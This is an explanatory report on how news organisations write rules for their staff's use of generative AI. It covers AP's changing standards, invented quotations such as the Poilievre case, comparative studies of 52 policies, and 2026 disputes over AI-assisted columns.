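# Newsroom Policies on Generative AI as an Early Form of Deployment Governance

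## Newsroom AI rules and what it means to govern deployment

A newsroom AI policy is a news organisation's written rules for its own use of artificial intelligence. News organisations began writing them in earnest in 2023, and the rules deal mainly with generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to instructions. *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026), a study of Norwegian newsrooms, reviews research which found that journalists use generative AI mostly for supporting work such as transcribing interviews and processing large sets of data. Some organisations publish their policies, while others keep them internal. The rules are of interest outside journalism because news organisations were among the first to govern AI as users, without having built the systems or having any authority over the companies that did.

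Newsrooms were automating stories well before generative AI. In July 2014 the Associated Press (AP) began publishing company earnings reports produced by software that inserted figures from a data feed into prewritten templates. Within a year AP was publishing more than 3,000 of them a quarter, ten times its earlier output, and its sports desk was considering doing the same, as White reported in *Automated earnings stories multiply*. Mistakes were rare, and almost all came from someone entering a wrong number. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, after which any reporter could produce a fluent article on any subject in seconds. Early in 2023 the technology site CNET embarrassed itself with AI-written articles. That spring the Poynter Institute, a journalism think tank, urged newsrooms to set standards and make them public, but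 by August AP was still only "one of a handful" to have done so, according to Bauder (2023) in *AP creates AI guidelines*. Axios' *Newsrooms grapple with rules for AI* compared the first efforts: Insider made its writers responsible for every word, the Guardian required a senior editor's permission, Reuters adopted broad, flexible principles, and AP issued its first detailed standards.

### Hallucination and the invented quotation

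A hallucination is false material, such as an invented quotation, that an AI system presents as fact. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, prefers the term "confabulation" and notes the complaint that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, hallucinate because they predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training material, which often produces true sentences but doesn't guarantee them.

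OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, gave three different answers, all wrong. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows regular patterns, but dissertation titles and birthdays do not, so a model that has not learned the fact can only produce a plausible guess. The usual tests make this worse because they reward right answers and do not penalise wrong ones, so a model that always answers outscores one that sometimes declines. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini declined to answer 1 percent, got 75 percent wrong and got 24 percent right. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent, got 26 percent wrong and got 22 percent right.

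The exact words a politician spoke on a particular afternoon are an arbitrary fact, but the politician's manner of speaking is a pattern with thousands of examples to draw on, so an invented quotation tends to sound right.

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about current affairs. A fifth of the answers had major accuracy problems and a third had serious sourcing problems. heise's *European Broadcasting Union* reported that the share of answers with significant faults had fallen from 51 to 37 percent since an earlier BBC study. The study tested consumer assistants of 2025, so the rates do not carry over to whatever tool a newsroom uses in late 2026.

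Invented quotations still reach print. In April 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as calling members of parliament who switch parties "turncoats" and telling them to resign that night. He said neither. In the speech that the newspaper now quotes, he proposed letting constituents petition to remove such members. According to the newspaper's correction, an AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as a quotation. Tobitt (2026) reproduces the correction in *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette.

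A fabricated quotation does more harm than a wrong date, for reasons the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued for libel over quotations in a New Yorker article that did not match the tapes of his interviews. The justices reasoned that readers take quotation marks to mean the speaker's own words, and use those words to judge the speaker for themselves instead of relying on the author's judgement. A fabricated quotation can injure the speaker by attributing a false statement of fact to them, such as a confession to a crime. It can also injure through its manner, when the words suggest a trait or an attitude that the speaker does not have, as "turncoats" does.

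The same judgment also shows how little the law does about careless misquotation. A public figure who sues for libel in the United States must prove that the publisher knew the words were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were, so negligence is not enough. The Court also held that an altered quotation counts as false only if the alteration materially changes the meaning. A reporter who merely trusted an AI tool would probably escape liability under these rules, which leaves the newsroom largely responsible for preventing such errors.

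Ordinary editing is a weak defence against invented quotations and sources. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that his book about truth went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes with 26 unsound quotations still in it. Editors look for passages that read badly, and an invented quotation usually reads well. Invented people are as easy to miss, and quoting them attributes views to a real organisation that nobody there holds. In a June 2026 post in Techdirt's *hallucinations* collection, Josh Richman named five nonexistent people whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months as experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

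### Providers, states and deployers

Three parties could try to prevent a case like the Poilievre quotation. The company that supplies the AI system can set rules for its model. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, under which a model should indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. A government can pass laws governing AI companies, the organisations that use their systems, or both. An organisation that uses a system can set rules for its own staff.

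The two private parties are usually called the provider and the deployer. In the European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A newspaper whose reporters use ChatGPT is a deployer. News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* describes an editorial assistant that AP built on OpenAI's technology to translate stories and draft headlines. A news organisation that offered such a tool under its own name in Europe could also count as a provider.

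Newsroom AI policies are rules set by deployers. They are a form of deployment governance, the rules and checks that determine who may use an existing AI system, where and how. The case for rules at this level, on top of those for models, is that much of the risk depends on how a system is used. NIST makes the general point that measures against risks in a model may differ from measures against risks in a particular application. A provider can lower the rate of invented quotations for all its customers at once, but it cannot tell whether a given sentence will end up in a reporter's private notes or on a front page. The newsroom knows where the sentence will appear, has or can get the recording of the speech being quoted, and has authority over the person about to publish.

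Newsrooms lack control over the AI system itself. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research review from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, cites a 2025 study by Piasecki and Helberger of the terms of service of 16 AI tools. Most of the contracts let the developer change the terms without notice. Only a few of the largest and richest news organisations can realistically build their own tools. A newsroom may therefore write careful rules for a product that later changes. Newsroom policies also rarely give staff practical guidance on choosing or buying outside tools.

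### How a newsroom decides

In most news organisations a reporter gathers the material and writes the story, an editor questions and reshapes it, and other editors check the language, the headline and any legal risk before publication. Larger organisations also have a standards desk, where a few senior editors interpret the house code, advise on hard cases and oversee corrections. The code is normally much older than any AI policy. The Associated Press's code of February 2006, for example, required accurate and precise quotations.

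Such codes can specify exactly who does what. The Associated Press (2024), in its *Statement of News Values and Principles*, requires reporters to get a news manager's approval before sending a story that uses an anonymous source to the desk. The manager must know who the source is and vet the material, and editors may use it only once they are sure this has happened. When AP corrects an error, staff must label the ​correction as a correction, not as a clarification or a minor edit. Staff who breach the code can be dismissed.

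AI rules joined this structure. When AP issued its first set in August 2023, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* told staff to treat the output of AI tools as "unvetted source material". That placed AI output under sourcing rules that every AP journalist already knew. The principle can also outlast any particular list of permitted tasks, which is useful because AP has since changed the list, most recently in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

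Borrowing from an old code can also leave AI rules too vague. The rule on anonymous sources works because it specifies who must check what, and when. An instruction to use AI "appropriately" or under "human oversight" specifies none of these. Newsrooms had the same problem when photo editing went digital. CNTI notes that they banned "excessive" retouching, but journalists and editors could disagree about what was excessive.

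Standards editors seldom write AI rules alone. In *On Controlled Change* (2025), interviewees in Dutch newsrooms said that editors and managers had worked on the rules with digital departments and outside experts, and one called the result a "living document". At AP a committee met monthly in 2023, and Barrett told Bauder that she expected to update the guidance every three months. Frequent revision keeps rules in step with the tools, but *The GenAI Catch-22* reports a finding by Dodds and colleagues that it can also leave journalists unsure what they may do. Who writes the rules also matters. CNTI reviews earlier research that traced gaps in social media policies to the distance between the editors who wrote them and the reporters who had to follow them.

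### Wire services, broadcasters and newspapers

News organisations differ in their funding sources and legal obligations, which is a reason to expect their AI rules to differ accordingly.

Wire services sell text, pictures and video to other outlets. AP is a not-for-profit cooperative that serves its members, Reuters belongs to the listed company Thomson Reuters, and Agence France-Presse (AFP) draws part of its income from the French state. Their direct customers are editors, and News Machines reports, citing AP staff, that many of AP's customers wanted no generative AI in the material they received. AP's scale also raises the risk, since it produces about 2,000 articles and 3,000 photographs a day, compared with roughly 200 articles at the New York Times. Once AP has sent out a false quotation, it may appear on sites that AP does not control, and AP can only ask the subscribers who used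 it to carry the correction. Wire services therefore have a strong motive to keep AI output out of what they transmit, whatever they allow internally.

Public broadcasters answer to a public that has limited choice about paying for them. A licence fee funds most of the BBC's work under a Royal Charter, while Parliament and advertising fund the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC). Regulators oversee both, and both have duties of accuracy and balance that the law does not impose on newspapers in Britain or North America. They also work in audio and video, where a synthetic voice or face may mislead more directly than text. One would therefore expect them to emphasise openness with the audience. Funding does affect other rules of this kind. Marketplace's *Standards of practice*, the code of a US public radio programme, requires a host to tell listeners when a donor to the parent organisation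 becomes part of a news story.

Newspapers have the most freedom to set their own AI rules. The New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times depend heavily on subscribers, while the Guardian, owned by the Scott Trust, keeps its website free and asks readers for contributions. None of them needs a licence to publish, and they face legal action mainly after publication, through libel or copyright suits. Their editors can therefore base AI rules on their own judgement and on what they think readers are paying for.

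That judgement varies even between similar papers. In August 2026 the Financial Times put a notice on a column by a Harvard economist who had used AI to condense his draft, because the paper's code bars AI from the writing process. Less than two weeks later, Tobitt records, the Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI without telling readers. Its opinion editor argued that what mattered was whether the piece expressed the author's genuine view. Both papers sell business news to subscribers, so the kind of organisation can explain only some of the difference.

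### The four questions

Whatever its business, an organisation that writes an AI policy has to settle four things:

1. What may staff do with AI?
2. What does the organisation tell its audience about that use?
3. Who checks the output before publication?
4. Who answers for it when something goes wrong?

The Poilievre quotation raises all of these questions. A newsroom might let reporters ask an AI tool what a politician has said, or allow this only as a way of finding the original speech. It might tell readers about the tool in the article, on a general policy page, or only after an error. It might leave the checking to the reporter alone or require a second person to see the transcript. In its correction, the Times blamed the reporter for not verifying what the tool returned. It could also have blamed the editor who approved the story, or itself for giving staff a tool that can present a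 summary as a quotation.

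## How alike the published policies are

News organisations began writing policies on generative AI at about the same time, and researchers soon compared them. The policies cover similar topics. Nearly all call for disclosure and human review, but few explain how either should work, and very few mention enforcement. The comparisons rely mainly on documents from 2023, so they describe early policies better than current ones.

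### Fifty-two policies from twelve countries

The most detailed comparison is *Policies in Parallel*, an Oxford study by Becker, Simon and Crum (2025). They chose twelve countries where they knew of at least one AI policy by August 2023, ten in Europe and North America plus Brazil and India, and contacted 207 media organisations, mostly the leading ones in each country. Of these, 127 never replied, 11 had no policy, 7 were still writing one and 10 would not share theirs, which left 52 documents. The researchers found 33 of these online, received 8 from the organisations and got the other 11 by other routes, including confidential contacts. The sample includes AP, Reuters, the BBC, CBC and the Financial Times, but not AFP, the Guardian, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Of the 33 documents with a known date, 29 appeared in 2023. The oldest came from Finland's press council in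 January 2020 and the newest from July 2023.

The comparison used 50 questions. Fifteen were open, such as which professional values a policy names, and 35 had fixed answers, such as whether it mentions data privacy. Two people independently answered the 35 fixed questions for every document and disagreed in 68 of 1,820 cases. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The counts are therefore a reliable guide to whether a topic appears in a policy, but they do not measure how well the policy deals with it.

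| What the policy contains | Policies (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A call to disclose AI use | 47 |
| Permitted uses | 45 |
| Human supervision of AI | 44 |
| Warnings about AI's pitfalls | 36 |
| Prohibited uses | 35 |
| A statement that the policy will be updated | 33 |
| Data privacy | 28 |
| Protection of sources | 28 |
| Algorithmic bias (unfair patterns in a system's output) | 19 |
| Dependence on technology companies | 5 |
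| A means of enforcement | 4 |

The study concluded that the policies were alike on almost two thirds of the items it coded. An item counted as alike when more than 60 percent of the documents shared an answer. That threshold is low for a yes-or-no question, because the more common answer always covers at least half of the documents. Some of the similarity also comes from shared omissions, such as the lack of any means of enforcement in 48 policies. Agreement on disclosure and human supervision is well above the threshold but weaker than it seems, because 39 of the 47 policies that call for disclosure do not say what form it should take, and only 34 of the 52 require human supervision of AI text at all times.

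### Comparing the wording

Two policies can cover the same topics in quite different words, so the study's September 2023 preprint (Becker, Simon and Crum, 2023) also measured how much text the documents shared. The researchers machine-translated the foreign-language policies into English, removed numbers, punctuation and very common words, and split each text into overlapping blocks of five words. In an example Crum gave to The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, "I see the dog run fast" contains two blocks, "I see the dog run" and "see the dog run fast". If "quickly" replaces "fast", only the first block stays the same.

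The study turned each document into a list of counts, one for each block, and calculated the cosine distance between every pair of lists:

distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| |B|)

Here A · B multiplies the two documents' counts for each block and adds up the results, and dividing by |A| and |B| adjusts for their length. The distance is 0 when two texts contain the same blocks in the same proportions and 1 when they share none. Each of the two dog sentences has two blocks, one of them shared, so the distance is 1 − 1/(√2 × √2), or 0.5.

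As a benchmark, the researchers ran the same calculation on ten general editorial codes, including those of Sky News and Die Zeit. The most common distance between two editorial codes was between 0.4 and 0.6, while for two AI policies it was above 0.6, so the AI policies were less alike in wording than the older codes. Crum tentatively suggested that the older codes had had longer to converge.

The choice of benchmark may account for part of the gap. Documents tended to cluster by original language even after translation, and seven of the ten benchmark codes were in German. More than half of the benchmark pairs shared a language, a much larger proportion than among the AI policies. None of the ten organisations was in the AI sample, so the test never compared a newsroom's AI policy with its own older code. The journal version of the study no longer lists the text comparison among its methods,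 which is another reason to treat the result as preliminary.

### Does funding make a difference?

Commercial organisations wrote more specific policies. In the Oxford sample, 30 of the 39 private organisations listed both permitted and prohibited uses, compared with 4 of the 13 public ones. The public group is small, and the study labels only nine organisations as public broadcasters. The other four are probably the sample's press councils and professional associations, which write for a whole profession and have less reason to list particular uses. Even if none of those four listed both, the share among the broadcasters would be 4 of 9, still well below the private share.

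Public and private organisations called for disclosure at similar rates (12 of 13 and 35 of 39). Public organisations were more likely to require constant human supervision of the algorithm (4 of 13, compared with 5 of 39). News agencies were the most permissive group, with 5 of the 6 allowing AI both for gathering information and for tasks such as writing headlines and summaries.

Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) put more weight on funding. In *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, they compare policies, trial reports, industry presentations and other public documents from Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian up to 2025. They argue that each organisation's use of AI follows from its funding and mission. In their account, Reuters prioritises speed because its financial clients lose money over a 30-second delay, the publicly funded BBC is cautious, and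 the Guardian, which has no shareholders, puts editorial principle first. They expect AI to widen these differences.

Three organisations are too few to establish this, because Reuters, the BBC and the Guardian differ in many other ways, such as size, medium and customers. But the two studies are compatible, because the Oxford study counted the topics in policy documents, and organisations can write similar documents while using AI very differently. Documents also go out of date quickly. The Guardian revised its guidance in March 2026, after the period Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi studied.

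### Beyond Europe and North America

de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds (2024), in *Guiding the Way*, cast a wider net. They gathered 37 public guidelines from 17 countries, with dates from February 2017 to October 2023, by following references from one document to the next, consulting experts and searching online. The sample includes some bodies that are not news organisations, such as the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom. About half of the organisations are also in the Oxford sample, so the two studies do not provide fully independent evidence.

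The authors used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then read the documents closely. They interpreted the three resulting groups as responsible development of AI, editorial values, and protection of users and creators. Many documents did not belong clearly to any one group because their vocabulary overlapped so much. In the close reading, the authors found human oversight throughout. This reading relied on one main coder, and they report no measure of agreement between coders, so its findings are less firm than the Oxford counts.

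The study's main contribution is to show where the guidelines came from. Thirty-two of the 37 came from Europe or North America, and none came from Africa or the Middle East. The other five all appeared in or after May 2023, later than the best-known European ones. The study warns that newsrooms in poorer countries may adopt Western rules that ignore local problems, such as tools that work badly in local languages.

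In February 2026, CNTI reviewed this research and found three peer-reviewed comparisons, the two above and a third that covered 26 news outlets and 18 international bodies. Their samples add up to more than 130 policies, but only 97 are distinct because researchers have often studied the same documents. CNTI describes the same pattern, in which policies agree on disclosure, supervision and checking but give little practical detail. It also cites a late 2024 survey of 221 journalists in the Global South, about 80 percent of whom said their newsroom had no AI policy. The similarity has therefore been found only among organisations with written policies, most of them in rich countries.

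### Did newsrooms copy one another?

Both research teams attribute the similarity to institutional isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in the same field to become alike. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell set out three causes in 1983. Organisations may respond to the same outside pressure, such as a law; employ people with the same training and professional norms; or imitate respected peers, especially when they don't understand a technology well and their own goals are unclear.

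Becker and colleagues favour imitation as the explanation for the similarity. Newsrooms wrote their policies in a rush, amid the uncertainty that ChatGPT had just created. The BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk had published early, became well known at industry conferences and were at the centre of the main cluster in the text comparison. The few people who worked on AI in newsrooms also met through programmes such as JournalismAI at the London School of Economics. Having a policy that resembles the BBC's also makes a news organisation look responsible. Becker and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they observed the similarity but not the process that produced it.

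Legal pressure cannot explain much of the similarity between the policies. The EU's AI Act did not become law until 2024, and in July 2026 the Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) still described news organisations as left to decide their own rules.

Shared professional values are a stronger alternative explanation for the similarity. Journalists everywhere learn to verify information and take responsibility for what they publish, so a newsroom that had never seen another's policy would probably still require someone to check AI output. However, Becker and colleagues point out that earlier research found little similarity among newsrooms' social media policies, even though the same values applied to them. The comparison is suggestive, but the earlier studies used different samples and methods. Social media policies also deal largely with how journalists behave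 in public, which leaves more room for disagreement than whether to publish invented facts.

Comparing arbitrary details is one way to separate the two explanations. Two newsrooms can independently decide that they need human review, but if they also put the AI notice in the same place and in the same words, copying is more likely. The Oxford policies mostly don't share such details. Only eight specify how to disclose AI use, and those eight differ on whether to use bylines, endnotes, text boxes or registers. This suggests that shared values and a shared problem account for much of what the policies have in common.

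There is also some evidence of direct borrowing. de-Lima-Santos and colleagues quote almost the same sentence from the policies of the Dutch news agency ANP and the newspaper de Volkskrant. The sentence warns that AI texts may look promising but contain errors and reinforce biases. The researchers date ANP's policy to March 2023 and de Volkskrant's to May. Unless one of the quotations is misattributed, one newsroom copied the other or both used a common source.

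*On Controlled Change* draws on interviews with 13 people from nine Dutch organisations, including ANP and de Volkskrant, held between May and August 2023. One editor described bringing data scientists onto the news floor to explain what AI could do, but said of the ethical framework that "we have to sketch them ourselves". The same editor called the protocol a living document because people might think differently in six months. Internal discussion of this kind does not rule out borrowing, since a newsroom can take a sentence from a rival and still argue at length about what it should mean. The interviews were not designed to trace where the wording came from, and nobody has yet published the drafting history that would settle the question.

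### Templates

A shared template could also make policies alike without any newsroom copying another. The best-known example is the Poynter Institute's *Template for a basic newsroom generative AI policy* (McBride, Mahadevan and Elkins, 2024), which has blanks for the newsroom's name, its AI committee and its approved tools. Staff who want to use AI must fill in a form describing the journalistic purpose, how they will check the results, who will oversee the work and what could go wrong.

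This template cannot explain the similarity in the Oxford sample or in the 37 guidelines, because its August 2024 version lists its first revision in March 2024, months after both samples end. Earlier guidance from press councils and professional associations may have had a similar effect, and some of those documents are in the samples.

Policies written since 2024 may well owe more to templates. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computing and journalism at Northwestern University, told The Journalist's Resource that small newsrooms had little need to start from scratch and could begin with the Paris Charter, a set of principles initiated by Reporters Without Borders. But Poynter's template leaves many decisions open. For example, it offers a choice of "is/is not permitted" for AI-written social media posts and lets each newsroom decide whether AI may write summaries. Two newsrooms could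 therefore use the same template, cover the same topics and arrive at opposite rules, and a study that counted only topics would record their policies as alike.

### What most policies leave out

Bias in tools that newsrooms buy is one of the clearest gaps in the policies. Only 19 of the 52 Oxford policies mention algorithmic bias, and only 14 provide for human supervision of the algorithm. CNTI finds that policies focus on what AI produces and give little attention to the system that produced it. Its example is translation software that renders doctors as men and nurses as women. Human review of each article is a poor way to catch this, because every sentence may be grammatical and plausible. The bias appears only when someone compares many translations with their originals.

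Most policies also don't mention dependence on suppliers. Five of the 52 do, and nine refer to cooperation with outside bodies of any kind. de-Lima-Santos and colleagues argue that a promise of fairness or privacy is only an aspiration if the newsroom relies on a model it does not control. They recommend internal audits, contract terms and rules for choosing suppliers. McBride and colleagues include some of this in Poynter's template. They tell technical staff to vet suppliers and test products before using them on anything the public will see, and they recommend running models on the newsroom's own hardware where possible.

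The policies often leave key words undefined. CNTI notes that some permit "proper" or "appropriate" uses without explaining either word, and Poynter's template includes a promise to publish the instructions given to an AI tool "when appropriate", also without explanation. Reporters then have to guess how an editor will interpret the word. The Mexican news organisation La Silla Rota tried to reduce the guesswork by building a chatbot that answers its journalists' questions about when they may use AI.

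The most striking omission is enforcement. Only four of the 52 policies mention any mechanism for it, so Becker and colleagues call the vast majority "essentially toothless". That judgement may be too harsh, because they examined the AI documents separately from the general codes that many newsrooms already enforce. AP, for instance, can dismiss staff for breaching its code, whether or not its AI rules mention dismissal. Some organisations also have longer internal instructions that the researchers did not see. Diakopoulos regards the public versions as statements of an organisation's goals, not as enforceable rules. Fifteen of the 52 documents were addressed only to people outside the organisation, and a newsroom would have little reason to describe its disciplinary procedures in those.

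## Permitted and prohibited uses

Newsrooms have four main ways to specify which uses of AI they allow. They can list permitted or prohibited tasks, approve particular tools, forbid certain kinds of published material, or require an editor's permission. Most combine at least two of these.

### Tasks, tools, outputs and permissions

Future (2024), the British publisher of magazines and websites such as TechRadar, lets staff use AI to suggest headlines and interview questions, turn spoken briefs into written ones, look for patterns in large public datasets, and correct spelling and grammar in raw copy. Staff may not use it to write original content or to rewrite raw copy or existing articles. Task-based rules like these are easy to teach, because a reporter normally knows the difference between transcribing an interview and drafting a story. They work less well when tasks overlap. Correcting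 the grammar of a clumsy sentence, which the policy allows, often means rewriting it, which the policy forbids.

A differently worded version on Future's website still bars AI from generating articles from scratch, or from drafting them where no human has done the core reporting. But it allows AI to condense finished human-written text or turn it into social media posts. This version bases its limits on who did the reporting, while the August 2024 version bases them on who produced the words. An editor who used AI to shorten a colleague's finished article would comply with the website version but probably breach the August 2024 one.

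Future's list also covers only tools that the company has approved. Approving tools lets a newsroom examine a supplier's contract and security once, instead of leaving each reporter to judge. But AI features now come inside ordinary software. *Our AI Policy* (2026), from the South African news site GroundUp, counts Grammarly, the editing tools in Microsoft Word and Google's AI search summaries as AI. A complete ban under this definition would affect almost everyone who uses a word processor. GroundUp instead prefers articles written by humans and requires contributors to tell editors if AI has drafted or rewritten sentences, summarised sources or presented facts.

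Rules about output apply regardless of how the work was made. AP does not alter any element of a news photograph, so a picture with an added figure breaks its rules whether someone used an image generator or Photoshop. An editor who has the original file can check compliance by comparing it with the picture. Editors can't check text this way, because a paragraph drafted by a model may look exactly like one drafted by a reporter.

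The last method is to let someone senior decide whether a use is allowed. The Guardian did this in 2023, and CBC News requires its Standards Office to approve facial recognition or voice matching in investigations. The BBC's *Guidance* on AI explains where, when and how staff and freelancers should get further advice on a proposed editorial use. Requiring approval suits a technology that changes quickly, because nobody has to foresee every use. It also takes up editors' time, and two reporters with the same request may get different answers unless somebody records and circulates the decisions.

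### The nine organisations compared

Some of the nine organisations have not published a detailed policy. AFP's position here comes from an interview its chairman, Fabrice Fries, gave to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. *Human judgment must guide AI use in journalism, says AFP chairman* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI can assist AFP's journalism but "we cannot generate content with AI". The New York Times has public principles, but its detailed instructions are internal and became known through a February 2025 report by the news site Semafor. CBC's rules are those its editor in chief, Brodie Fenlon, published in June 2023.

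The central sentence of the Guardian's March 2026 code, quoted in the trade magazine Creative Brands, allows AI to enhance journalists' expertise "but not replace it". The Financial Times also has a code, and Talking Biz News reported an earlier statement by the paper's editor on images and summaries. The Wall Street Journal adds AI-made summaries to articles after an editor has checked the summaries. Its opinion editor's defence of the Druckenmiller column shows what the paper accepts from contributors.

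| Organisation | Allowed | Not allowed, or only with approval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | Early research, transcription, translation, document summaries, grammar and spelling, search optimisation, headlines, story summaries | Replacing original reporting, source verification, fact-checking or editorial judgement | Revised standards, 2026 |
| Reuters | Uses consistent with broad principles of trust and accountability | Left flexible | Principles, 2023 |
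| AFP | Assistance, such as preparing interviews, organising information and editing video | Generating content | Chairman's statement, November 2026 |
| BBC | Uses that follow its editorial guidance; trials in 2025 of article summaries and of putting partners' copy into BBC style | Use outside the processes in its AI Handbook | Public guidance, regularly updated |
| CBC | Uses with direct human involvement | Recreating a presenter's voice or likeness, or identifying people by face or voice, without approval | Editor's statement, June 2023 |
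| New York Times | Suggested edits, research, interview questions, summaries, search headlines | Drafting or significantly revising articles; AI images and video, except to demonstrate the technology | Internal guidance, February 2025 |
| Guardian | Uses that enhance journalists' expertise, under active human control | Replacing that expertise | Editorial code, March 2026 |
| Financial Times | Finding stories; summaries considered, with human oversight | AI in the writing process; photorealistic AI images | Editorial code; editor's statement, 2023 |
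| Wall Street Journal | Summaries that an editor has checked; AI help with opinion columns | Columns that do not express the author's genuine view | Practice; opinion editor's statement, 2026 |

The organisations agree that AI may help with preparation but may not do the reporting. They differ over how far AI may shape the wording that readers see. AP and the New York Times allow AI headlines and summaries, and the Times also accepts suggested edits that do not amount to a significant revision. The Financial Times has the firmest rule on wording. AFP distinguishes between assisting and generating, but a headline that a model proposes and an editor accepts fits both descriptions.

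AFP is as cautious as one would expect of a wire service, but AP no longer is. AP's list of permitted uses is the longest of the nine and includes translations, headlines and story summaries that go to customers.

Under the Guardian's wording, a columnist who used AI to cut a draft from 1,200 words to 800 could reasonably say that this enhanced their expertise, and an editor could reasonably disagree. The Financial Times' rule avoids this dispute by forbidding the use, though many writers would consider it harmless.

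### How AP's standards changed

AP issued its first standards for generative AI on 16 August 2023 (Poynter, 2023), a month after signing a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The standards let staff experiment cautiously with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. AP explained that generative AI could not yet fully distinguish fact from fiction (Fortune, 2023). Amanda Barrett, then AP's vice president for standards, wanted staff to "do a little experimentation but also be safe".

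The ban on publishable content barred AI-generated text from stories, while the instruction to treat AI output as unvetted source material required reporters to verify any facts they took from it. A reporter could ask ChatGPT for the background to a dispute over fishing rights, confirm each point with documents or people, and then write the story. Together, the rules let reporters use AI output roughly as they would a tip from a stranger, as a lead to be checked.

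AP's next projects produce text for publication, which its 2023 standards had ruled out. Its product page, *Artificial intelligence Innovation*, describes English-to-Spanish article translation as already in service, with a person checking the results, and lists headlines and story summaries as pilots. All three start from a finished AP article, so the model does not have to supply facts of its own, and an editor can check its output against text that AP journalists have already verified.

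The term "unvetted source material" fits these uses awkwardly. A reporter vets a tip by finding independent confirmation, but an editor vets a translation by reading it against the original, which requires fluency in both languages. An editor vets a summary by looking for distortions as well as false statements, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a denial that appears late in the original.

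According to News Machines, AP's standards team prohibited generated images from the start, as well as sending customers anything a journalist had not reviewed. AP kept both prohibitions throughout. They apply to what AP sends out, so it could add tasks without changing them.

In 2026 AP replaced its narrow exceptions with the broad list in the table. The revision was public by 26 July, when MediaPost summarised it. Patrick White's newsletter of 19 October, *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026), listed AP's announcement among that week's items, which is either a late notice of the same revision or a sign of a further update.

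In 2023 the default was a ban on using AI to produce anything for publication. Reporters can now use it for a set of ordinary tasks, and only the core of the job remains off limits: original reporting, verifying sources, checking facts and editorial judgement. A journalist must still review all output.

Some of the newly listed tasks carry more risk than others. Anyone can check a translation against the original, but early research and document summaries go into a reporter's notes, which others may never see, and an error in them can later appear in a human-written story. The Poilievre quotation began as this kind of summary. An editor reviewing that article would have seen a plausible quotation in a reporter's copy and no AI output, so the safeguard for research has to be the reporter checking the source.

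### Five writers and their own ideas

Every policy in the table assumes that someone can tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text. This is hardest when a writer supplies the ideas and uses AI for the wording. Five publications faced such cases in 2026, and Tobitt records what each decided.

| Writer and outlet | What AI did | Outcome | What the outcome treats as improper writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
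| Jo Tarnawsky, Crikey | Proofreading, subheadings, some rephrasing | Removed | Any use in producing the article |
| Ricardo Hausmann, Financial Times | Condensed his draft | Breach, with a notice | Any AI wording, even when it only shortens the author's text |
| Cath Ellis, Sydney Morning Herald | Turned her own material into early drafts | Removed | Drafting, even from the author's own work |
| A reporter, Marie Claire Australia | Refined the wording | No breach | Something beyond rewording |
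| Stanley Druckenmiller, Wall Street Journal | Helped write his column | Defended | Text that does not express the author's view |

Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister, told the news site Crikey that she had used ChatGPT to "sense check" and proofread her article, and in some cases to find better phrasings, but not to write. Crikey removed that article and three earlier ones in the series. Its editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, said Crikey's guidelines prohibited AI, but admitted that nobody had sent them to Tarnawsky. The extent of the help is in dispute, since the AI professor Toby Walsh had publicly alleged that AI wrote much of the article.

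The Saturday Paper, a second Australian publication whose publisher does not allow AI to produce its journalism, added a note to an article by the same writer saying that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus. The two outlets had similar bans but chose different remedies. The stated uses also differed, though looking for a synonym is similar to asking for a better phrasing.

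Hausmann, the Harvard economist, used AI to shorten an existing draft, while Ellis, who studies academic integrity at Western Sydney University, used it before she began drafting. She uploaded 40,000 words of her own material to Microsoft's Copilot and based her early drafts on the resulting summary. She argued that the article was written "with AI" rather than "by" it. Her university called the use "sophisticated and appropriate". The Herald's executive editor, Luke McIlveen, replied that AI could not be used to write stories for publication.

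The guidelines of Nine, which owns the Herald, let editorial employees use AI for initial research, ideas, data analysis, headlines and key-point summaries. Ellis was an outside contributor, but her case shows how a permitted use on such a list can become a prohibited one. Her summary became prohibited only when she used it as a draft, which she could have done without new software or a new instruction.

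A Marie Claire article about the film of *The Odyssey* included a sentence the reporter had forgotten to delete, which compared two phrasings and called one of them "tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher, Are Media, said that the reporter had used AI to refine the wording and that its policy allowed this. The use was permitted, but nobody had read the result closely enough, and the article was taken down.

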